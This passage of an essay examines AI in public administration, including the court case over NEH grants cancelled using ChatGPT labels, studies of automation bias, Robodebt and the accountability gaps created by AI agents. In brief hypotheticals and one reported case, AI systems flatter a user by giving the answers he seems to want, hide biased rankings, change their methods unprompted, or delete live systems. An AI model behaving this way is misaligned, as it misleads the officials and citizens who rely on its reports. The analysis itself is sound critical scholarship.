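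### Comments written and sorted by AI

Public comment is supposed to expose such omissions. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Southern California's air-pollution authority proposed a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances, then rejected it after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The case shows how easily someone can now create the appearance of mass opposition, though it does not prove that the comments decided the outcome.

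Public Citizen opposes the use of AI in rulemaking but does not want to stop people from using it to write or edit their own comments. That seems right. A lorry driver who tells a chatbot how a rule on rest breaks would affect her, and sends the comment it writes, has taken part in the rulemaking, whereas a campaign that generates 1,000 letters in the names of people who have never heard of the rule is the only participant.

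A flood of comments makes it harder for officials to find the one comment that contains something new. In principle, the volume should not otherwise matter much, because comments are not votes and an agency can answer 20,000 identical objections with one good reply.

Agencies are also turning to AI to analyze public comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes two examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Transportation Department uses agentic AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

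If comments are not votes, sentiment is the wrong thing to look for in them. An engineer might strongly support a new pipeline-inspection rule but warn that one type of valve will burst at the test pressure. Software could correctly mark her comment as supportive, and the agency could still miss the warning, which could be the most important information in the record. If the agency then issued the rule unchanged, it would violate the requirement in *State Farm* to consider important aspects of the problem.

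Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that the old process already had flaws. Jones and Ünel point out that agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments, and that companies and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. AI that reads every comment properly might do better than a contractor who skims. Ascher suggests that an agency could test this by running the software on comments from past rulemakings and comparing the result with its own earlier analysis. It could also check whether the software picks out a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant.

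AI sorting helps the engineer participate if her warning reaches an official who can change the test pressure, but not if AI also drafts the reply and an official approves it unread. At an AI summit in January, a Transportation Department official predicted that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", according to ProPublica. In rulemaking, that could mean that software answers comments that other software wrote, and the people who must follow the rule have no influence on it.

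### Checking regulations against statutes

AI can also help legislators check whether agencies have stayed within their powers. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that campaigns to limit regulatory power, has built a database called the Nondelegation Project. According to McLaughlin and Scacchi's *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, the database links every part of the Code of Federal Regulations, more than 190,000 pages in all, to the statutes that the issuing agency cites as its authority.

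The software first labels each grant of power as specific or general. It then places the regulation in one of four categories:

- the statute directly requires it
- the statute authorises it but does not require it
- it is related to the statute, but the statute does not clearly require or authorise it
- it has nothing to do with the statute

The software also gives an explanation for each label. McLaughlin and Scacchi, who work with the foundation, report that the model they chose was 94% accurate in their tests. They found that 37% of more than 56,000 grants were general.

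This could tighten legislative control. Few members of Congress can compare thousands of regulations with the statutes behind them, but a committee could take the regulations in the last category and ask the agencies to explain them. Congress could then narrow the statute, approve the regulation by law or leave both unchanged. In German terms, this would strengthen the substantive strand of legitimation, because it would help parliament see whether officials are following its statutes.

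The results need human checking. If the 6% error rate held for all 56,000 grants, more than 3,000 labels would be wrong. Being general also does not make a grant unlawful, since US courts readily accept broad language. The database starts from existing regulations, so it cannot show where Congress ordered an agency to make a rule and the agency never did. A legislature that wanted its statutes carried out would also have to start from the statutes and look for the regulations they require.

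It also matters who acts on the findings. McLaughlin and Scacchi present the project partly as a resource for deregulation, at a time when a presidential order directs agencies to find and repeal potentially unlawful rules. According to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft the documents. Congress gains control over agencies if it uses such a list to question them, but loses control if an agency uses the same software to repeal rules that Congress wanted. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey warned that AI review of existing rules could compromise transparency and accountability, according to The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021). An agency that relies on an AI label would still have to give reasons that satisfy *State Farm*.

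### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates plans to combine AI drafting and checking of laws in one official programme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that connects federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services. The system is supposed to track how laws affect the population and the economy and to suggest amendments. The government expects it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%.

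This goes further than the Transportation Department's plan, because the system would help decide which laws need changing before anyone asks for a draft. Someone has to choose which effects of a law it tracks. If it measures what a tenancy law costs landlords but not how often tenants have to move, it will tend to suggest amendments that favor landlords.

The programme also faces fewer outside checks than American rulemaking. An American agency must publish its proposal, answer comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. The UAE's Federal National Council can debate bills and propose changes, but the country's rulers can enact a law without its agreement. Faster drafting therefore mostly increases what the executive can do.

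A democracy that copied the programme could have a milder version of the same problem. If AI cut the time needed to prepare a bill from ten months to three, the same staff could prepare about three times as many bills, but members of parliament would not read any faster. Without more time or better tools of their own, they would adopt more choices they had never noticed.

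## When human approval counts as a decision

A parliament that passes a bill its members have not read has still made a law, because constitutions require members to vote for a bill but not to understand it. Courts sometimes expect more of officials and may ask whether the person who signed a decision actually made it. An authority that has a human approve everything its AI agent proposes may therefore have less legal protection than it expects.

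Suppose an agent recommends refusing a tenant's hardship supplement and an official signs the refusal. She has made a real decision only if the law lets her settle the claim, she can see the tenant's circumstances as well as the agent's conclusion, she has time to consider them, and she can reject the recommendation without her manager reversing or punishing her. Her approval is only formal if any of these conditions is missing, or if the computer system doesn't let her enter a different answer.

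She may still agree with the agent every time, as long as she would have answered differently if the file had given her a good reason to. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists similar conditions, but adds that the overseer must have intentions that fit the role. This addition is useful because an official who only wants to clear her queue may have all the power and time she needs and never use them.

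### Decisions that someone else dictates

English courts dealt with this problem long before it involved software. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel out of good farmland, and the housing minister had the power to decide its planning appeal. His policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused permission. The High Court quashed the refusal, holding that the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. He could have a policy and give the agricultural view great weight, but he had to remain willing to disagree with it.

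A rule that officials must refuse every tenant an agent scores below 40 would give the agent the same veto the agriculture minister had. An official's signature on each letter would not change this, since the housing minister had also taken responsibility for his refusal.

The Court of Appeal was more lenient in *Audit Commission v Ealing London Borough Council* (2005). The Commission rated councils' overall performance, and under its rules a council that got no stars from the social care inspectorate could not get a good overall rating. Ealing argued that the inspectorate had therefore made the Commission's decision for it. The court disagreed, because the Commission had itself decided how much the stars should count.

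An authority could defend its reliance on an agent in the same way, by saying that officials studied the agent's scores and chose the cut-off themselves. This is a good argument if the officials know what the score measures and have tested it. It is much weaker for a hardship supplement, where someone must be able to consider unusual cases.

### "The one who decides must hear"

The leading American cases arose in the 1930s, after the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this were true, because the statute required a full hearing and "the one who decides must hear".

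The Court allowed the secretary's staff to take the evidence, sift it and summarise it, as long as he then considered it himself. An agency could argue that an AI agent may do the same work. But a secretary who doubts a staff member's summary can ask her what she left out and expect her to remember. He can also ask a language model, though its answer is weaker evidence of what it left out.

By the time the case returned in 1938, the secretary, Henry Wallace, had testified that he dipped into the record, read the agents' brief and discussed the matter with his staff. The Court thought this was enough, but it struck down the order because the agents had never had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. In another *Morgan* decision in 1941, the Court said that nobody should have questioned the secretary about his reasoning, just as nobody may question a judge about how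 she reached a verdict.

So the decision-maker must consider the evidence, but a challenger can rarely ask whether she did. Courts have since allowed such questions mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith. This restraint is reasonable, because officials could hardly work if every decision led to an interrogation. But as a result, a court usually cannot tell a hurried signature on an agent's recommendation from a careful one.

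### The humanities grants

A mass cancellation of research grants in April 2025 is an unusually well-documented exception. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. Congress gave the power to award its grants to a chairperson, whom the president appoints with the Senate's approval. The chairperson must normally get advice from a council of 26 private citizens before awarding a grant. Over three days, more than 1,400 people and organisations received letters ending NEH grants worth over $100 million in all. The letters carried the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald.

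Several scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant-holders sued. In May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She found that two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting unit, had made the decisions. The two employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had no earlier experience of government, grants or the humanities.

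After the president ordered agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), NEH's own staff began the review by rating each grant from the Biden years as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox separately searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists, including one called "Craziest Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had marked as not applicable. He pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

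The words "at all" set a very low bar, and ChatGPT answered yes for a great many projects. One was the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, on the grounds that it celebrated the area's historic architecture and culture. Others were an edition of surviving Roman laws and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to satisfy him. That is plausible, but the prompt's wording alone could explain many of the answers.

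Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets DOGE used to compile its final lists. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived.

### Who decided?

The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision. He had formal authority but little else that the four conditions for a real decision require.

Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons he was looking at. On 31 March Fox wrote to him that there was "pressure from the top" and that DOGE would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

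DOGE staff then drafted the letters, added McDonald's typed signature and sent them from an address outside NEH. He had agreed to the use of his name. When lawyers later asked him why some grants had survived and similar ones had not, he could not say.

McMahon called McDonald's name a "fig leaf". It did not turn DOGE's decision into NEH's, because he could only recommend keeping a grant and had no power to save it.

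A court could accept the approval of an official who approves everything without much thought and still reject the approval of one whom others overrule when she objects. The Supreme Court remarked in *Consumers' Research* that an agency's approval counts however freely it is given, but in that case the private company's figures could not take effect unless the agency approved them. McDonald had tried to withhold approval for cancelling particular grants, and the cancellations went ahead anyway.

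### Why the cancellations were ultra vires

An act is ultra vires if it exceeds the legal power of the person or body that did it. American courts seldom strike down government action on this ground alone when no statute provides for a challenge. The challenger must normally show that officials plainly exceeded their powers, not merely that they misread a statute.

McMahon found that DOGE met this high standard because Congress had given it no power over NEH grants. The government relied on the president's executive orders, but under those orders DOGE staff were to advise agency heads, and the agencies were to make the decisions. Government lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon held that even an order giving DOGE the power to decide would have failed, because a president cannot use an order to grant a power that Congress has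 given to someone else.

Under this part of the ruling, Fox would have lacked authority even if he had carefully reviewed every application himself instead of using ChatGPT. A genuine decision by McDonald would not necessarily have been lawful either. McMahon read the statute as tying the consequences for an existing grant to whether its recipient had kept to the grant's purposes and terms. That reading does not obviously allow a new government to cancel grants in bulk because it dislikes them.

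An agency might give its officials an "approve" button while a central technology unit chooses the AI agent, writes its instructions and overrules officials who disagree. The unit would then be in DOGE's position, and a court that followed McMahon would ask what statute gave the unit that power.

### Whose classifications were they?

The government also argued that any discrimination in the choice of grants was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it".

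She gave several reasons for attributing the classifications to the government. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and spared the grant, and Fox defended some of the classifications as correct in his testimony. She held that when the government uses an AI system's classifications in its official acts, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

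Careless approval therefore had opposite effects at two points in the same case. McDonald's signature did not make him the person who decided, but Fox's unthinking adoption of ChatGPT's answers did make them the government's. The two results can be reconciled because the first question was whether the government had the power to act, and the second was whether it must answer for what it did. If careless approval conferred power, officials could give their authority away by not paying attention. The government must still answer for what its officials carelessly approve, because otherwise it could avoid the constitution by using software that nobody checked.

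The attribution was easy here because Fox had asked a leading question and got the kind of answer he wanted. It would be harder if an agency told an agent to rank grants by scholarly merit and the agent marked down work on minority history without disclosing it. Under McMahon's reasoning about adoption, the ranking would still be the agency's. But some constitutional claims require proof that officials intended to discriminate, and adopting a biased ranking without noticing the bias does not clearly show that intent.

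### Free speech and equality

The other two grounds concern why DOGE cancelled the grants, not who had the power to do so. Under the First Amendment, the government may choose its own message, but when it funds private speech, it may not penalise the speakers for their viewpoint. McMahon held that NEH grants fund scholars' speech, not the government's, and that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants because it associated them with DEI. The accuracy of ChatGPT's labels did not matter, because DOGE acted on the viewpoint it believed it had found. She also held that cancelling grants because they dated from the Biden administration penalised a perceived political association.

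The equality finding rests on the Fifth Amendment. ChatGPT classified a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. The main difference was that the first project concerned an ethnic group. Fox testified that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it focused on one race. The government needed a very strong justification for using race in this way, and McMahon found that it had none.

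Each ground is independent of the others. If a properly authorised chair had considered every file and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, the speech and equality problems would remain. If DOGE had picked 1,400 grants by lottery, those problems would largely disappear, but it would still have had no power to cancel the grants. Having a human decision-maker with enough time and information would therefore solve only part of the problem.

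McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from giving them any effect, but did not order it to pay out the grants. The case has gone to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says on its case page, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, that the court is considering whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection.

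### How the court found out

The plaintiffs won largely because they saw documents that challengers rarely see. The government first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or explained how the grants were chosen. According to the Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government resisted producing more, and the plaintiffs said it had refused to search DOGE's records at all. After the court ordered it to produce more, it handed over about 3,700 further documents, and the officials had to testify.

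This is in tension with the *Morgan* rule against questioning officials about their reasoning. McMahon justified it with the Supreme Court's census decision, which allows courts to look behind an official record that does not show how the decision was really made. But someone first has to suspect that the record is misleading, as people did here after more than 1,400 nearly identical letters in three days. A tenant with one signed refusal has no comparable reason for suspicion, even if the official who signed it had as little influence as McDonald.

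### Do officials correct machines?

Unlike McDonald, most officials who review an AI system's recommendations can reject them. Whether they do so when they should is an empirical question.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), the best-known study in public administration, describes three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about teachers' performance along with other information that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None of the experiments showed that people followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

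The comparison was between two sources of advice, so people may trust both too much, although the result is often taken as good news. In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had been made alert to it by a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud.

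A later study for the European Commission's research service, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), tested 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They followed recommendations from a discriminatory AI system as often as those from a system designed to be fair, so human review did not remove the discrimination.

These experiments used simple recommendations. Language models write fluent reasons, which may make their mistakes harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got correct advice throughout and scored 84.9% on average. The other half got advice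 with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3%. The errors lowered their scores even though the doctors had learned that such systems make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

The closest evidence on welfare benefits comes from an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues (2026). They gave caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles difficult questions about eligibility for food stamps. Without help, the caseworkers answered 49% correctly. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time did 27 percentage points better. But when the chatbot was wrong about an easy question, their accuracy on it fell by about two-thirds.

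The result with the good chatbot also somewhat weakens the case for human review. The caseworkers overruled the chatbot many times when it was right. They scored about 76%, but would have scored at least 96% if they had accepted every suggestion.

Reviewing an agent's work can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Suppose an agent decides 6,000 claims and gets 96% right, leaving 240 errors. Officials correct half of these errors but also wrongly change 3% of the 5,760 correct answers. They remove 120 errors and add about 173, which raises the total from 240 to about 293. These rates are invented, but an authority that has never measured its own cannot know whether its reviews reduce or increase errors.

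Officials can still do better than the machine. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised, case by case, whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessments did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but both the algorithm alone and a language model would have done worse than the judge. The language model result may well be different with stronger models. As models improve, however, it becomes harder for reviewers to stay alert for errors. If only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, an official may see only correct ones for days.

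Experience outside experiments suggests that the workplace matters too. From 2014 Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that job-centre staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The low rate proves little on its own, but staff also mentioned a lack of time and a fear of trouble with their supervisors, which are poor reasons for accepting the software's result.

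### Green's criticism of human oversight

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green drew on evidence like this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because a human reviewer makes the systems look safe. When something goes wrong, the blame may then fall on a caseworker instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

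Green would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than have governments remove the humans and let the algorithms decide. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that Green puts too much weight on whether human review corrects errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a human may also be there to treat people with dignity, justify the result or take responsibility for it. Under German constitutional law, the official also serves to connect the decision to the voters. An official might serve these purposes even if she is no more accurate than the agent.

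But this reply does not justify approval that is only formal. A signature from someone who has not read a tenant's letter does little for her dignity, and under the German double-majority reasoning the official's own judgement must decide the case. Crootof and colleagues themselves want lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do and give her the means to do it.

The humanities grant cancellations offer evidence for both sides. McDonald's name made them look lawful, which is what Green fears. But his email objecting to some of them became some of the best evidence that he had not made the decision himself. Even a reviewer with no power may leave a record that a court can use, if she objects in writing and someone keeps the message.

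Others would reply that oversight has failed mostly because agencies did not give reviewers enough time, training and independence. If so, agencies should provide them. Green could accept this and ask the agency to show that it has done so, which is easy to check at least for time.

### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose an agent produces 6,000 recommendations a day and the authority assigns 20 officials to review them. After breaks and meetings, each official has six hours a day for reviews. Together they have 120 hours, or 72 seconds per recommendation.

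In 72 seconds, an official can probably check that the name on the letter matches the file and that the income figure is below the limit. She can't read a tenant's account of her debts and illness, compare it with the agent's summary and judge whether the agent gave it proper weight. If that takes 12 minutes, the 20 officials can properly consider 600 cases a day, a tenth of the total. The authority would need 200 officials to consider all 6,000.

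Real reviews can be much faster than this. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If McDonald had spent a full eight-hour day on the 1,477 grants on DOGE's lists, he would have had less than 20 seconds for each.

An average can mislead, because officials may need less than 12 minutes for a claim that plainly meets the formula and an hour for a difficult one. The authority might therefore have officials review only refusals. If 1,200 of the 6,000 recommendations are refusals, officials have six minutes for each. That may be enough for many refusals, but not for a complicated request for the hardship supplement.

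The other 4,800 letters would then go out without anyone's approval. Most recipients would be pleased, and few would sue. But the authority could no longer say that its officials decide every claim, and it would need a legal basis for letting the agent grant public money.

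## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong

Some of the letters sent without anyone's approval will be wrong. A tenant ordered to repay £2,000 she never owed will want the order cancelled. She may also want to know why the mistake happened and whether her neighbour will get the same letter next month.

The political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that the questioning can become a dialogue, so a written statement of reasons may not be enough if nobody can answer a follow-up question.

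People also call someone "responsible" for causing harm, paying for it or putting it right. Suppose the tenant's employer misreported her pay. The employer caused the repayment order, the authority may be liable to compensate her, and a tribunal that had nothing to do with the mistake can cancel the order. All of that could happen without anyone at the authority explaining why it never checked the figure.

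### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used very simple software. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and treated the result as the recipient's income for each fortnight (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023, overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times, 2023).

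Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Her employer reports earnings of A$26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and the department would demand A$6,500. It could also add a 10% penalty.

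Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting each recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. They sometimes averaged earnings, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, and recipients had to disprove its figures. Some needed five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system had debts based on averaging.

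These debts had no legal basis, because the Social Security Act tied benefits to what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of policy, raised this problem in 2014. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. He authorised them to develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

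### Forums that failed

Several bodies could have called the department to account. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those debts but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for the department to continue. The tribunal could correct individual cases, but its decisions did not make the department explain or change its method.

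An oversight body can ask the right question and still make things worse by accepting a false answer, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation showed. The Department of Social Services first gave the Ombudsman a new internal opinion supporting averaging, but not the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. His report concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited it against journalists, opposition politicians and a critical Senate committee.

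In 2018 a private law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the department that commissioned the advice never had it finalised. The scheme ended only after two recipients took cases to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed in September 2019 that averages alone could not prove a debt.

Robodebt was meant to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to Royal Commission figures reported by InQueensland (2023). The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

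In 2021 the government settled a class action for A$112 million and consented to court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The recipients' lawyers later appealed against the settlement, using evidence from the Royal Commission. The New Daily (2025) reported that they planned to argue that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of power. The government settled again for a further A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be about A$3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

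The state accepted liability on a large scale, but because it settled, no court decided whether any official had abused a power. Taxpayers funded the compensation.

### What happened to the people in charge

Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed.

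A disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the Australian Public Service Commission's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services but not the other ten, SBS reported. The Royal Commission had referred only current staff for discipline, because nobody could sanction people who had left. It recommended changing the law to allow at least a formal finding against former officials.

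The most serious allegations went to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people investigated had acted corruptly. Mark Withnell had misled Social Services officials in 2015 about whether the plan involved averaging, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired. The investigators did not refer either for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions.

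The same investigation cleared Morrison and three senior officials of corruption. It accepted his evidence that he had seen no relevant inconsistency between the two documents. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers treated a department head's approval of a proposal as a guarantee that it had identified the legal issues. Ministerial responsibility made Morrison answerable for his department's failings without making him personally at fault. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the investigation's report as clearing him of misleading cabinet.

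The two inquiries disagree about how much a minister should have noticed. The later one is right that a busy minister can miss something without being dishonest. But the threshold for finding corruption is very high, and a minister cleared of it may still owe parliament a better explanation than that he relied on his department.

Proposals to cabinet must now state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point. The responsible ministers, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, said in their joint *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that all the investigations were complete.

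### What an adaptive agent would add

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, attributed the failure to human judgement about what machines could do, not to the machine. The software divided correctly. People decided to treat an average as proof, left the averaging out of the cabinet proposal and sent debt notices that did not explain the calculation. They also omitted the department's compliance phone number from the first letters, to push recipients online. Automation still mattered because it let the department send 20,000 notices a week without involving an official who might have rung an employer and found the mistake.

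An AI agent might well have avoided this error. It could notice that a woman's payslips stop in December and ask her employer about the rest of the year, as officials once did. But if it made a subtler mistake, the department would find that harder to correct. Robodebt applied one method to everyone, so once the government abandoned that method, officials could look for the debts that depended on it. An agent might average earnings only for people who wrote vague explanations, and might stop doing so after an update. The department would then have to reconsider a great many claims to identify the people affected.

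The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended making business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them. Such scrutiny would have exposed the scheme's income averaging very quickly. An agent built on a language model may have no written rule about averaging to publish.

It could also be harder to establish what people knew. Investigators could trace Robodebt through emails, minutes and legal advice in which officials discussed averaging. If an agent began averaging without being told to, officials could truthfully say that nobody had proposed it. The minister could say she relied on her department's assurance, and the department could say it relied on its supplier's. Each might have behaved reasonably even though nobody had checked.

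### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the responsibility gap, in 2004. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it well enough, and that the makers and operators of a machine that learns sometimes cannot. It makes no sense to blame the machine either, so for some harms there is nobody to blame.

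In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly argue that laws written for human decisions made one after another may not fit AI agents. An agent's actions may result from its training, its instructions and live data that no single person controls, and it can act faster than a supervisor can step in. But Medsker and Virmani object to treating an agent's "autonomy" as an explanation. If an agent deletes a company's live system, people still designed its training, authorised its use and gave it permission to delete things.

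This reply identifies people who should answer, but it does not fully close Matthias's gap. An official who decides to deploy an agent has not decided everything it will do. If she tested it carefully and it failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, it would be unfair to treat her as though she had made the bad decision herself, and everyone else involved might be blameless too.

However, accountability in Bovens's sense does not require blame. A minister can owe parliament an explanation for something that was not her fault, as in the Crichel Down affair. There can therefore be accountability even when no one is to blame, as long as someone can find out what happened and has to report it. The argument is also easy to abuse, because a department that skipped the tests will be tempted to call the result unforeseeable.

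### When agents pass work to other agents

Suppose a department's AI agent handles the tenant's claim but gets income figures from a private company, which uses one agent to estimate income and another to read documents. The income agent requests the amount and date of the tenant's latest payment from the document agent. Her payslip shows £3,600, with a note that this covers three months' work. The document agent accurately returns "£3,600, 28 March", and the income agent reports a monthly income of £3,600. The department's agent refuses her claim because that figure is above the £1,500 limit, although she earns £1,200 a month and qualifies.

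The official named as the agent's owner could explain what her office did when the tenant complained and whether earlier complaints should have warned her. She probably could not explain the error, because she would see only the figure the company sent.

The department could say why it automated these claims, whether it had tested all three agents together, and why it accepted the company's figures unchecked. The minister could defend the policy and suspend the system. She would know about the missing note only if the department had found out and told her.

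The company can best find out what went wrong, since the messages between its agents would show where the note disappeared. It still might not know why the income agent asked for so little, especially if another developer had trained the underlying model. And a company normally explains itself to its customer, not to parliament or the tenant.

Both sides are right about this case, since nobody controlled the whole chain but people chose every part of it. The tenant still has no explanation. The department is the natural body to give her one because it decided to rely on the company, but it can do so only if its contract entitles it to the company's records and requires the company's staff to answer questions.

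Robodebt did not involve AI agents, but it is a warning that an outside supplier's knowledge is of little use to parliament if the department can avoid receiving it. The department hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's operational problems, but never took delivery of the critical report the firm prepared. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded the firm's documents in 2025, none recorded an instruction from the department not to finish the report.

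Long chains of people can be just as confusing as chains of agents. The anti-corruption investigators held 35 days of private hearings and called 39 witnesses, largely to work out which officials had known about averaging and what they had told each other. A former department head said she had no recollection of one important conversation. If the department keeps proper logs, messages between agents could be better evidence than officials' memories, although investigators cannot put an agent under oath.

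### A framework for bureaucracies

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that governments can avoid these gaps by design. Their main concern is "ethics sinks", in which people mistake an AI system for a moral agent and so overlook that no human is answering for the result. For example, a department would create an ethics sink if it announced that it had disciplined its AI agent.

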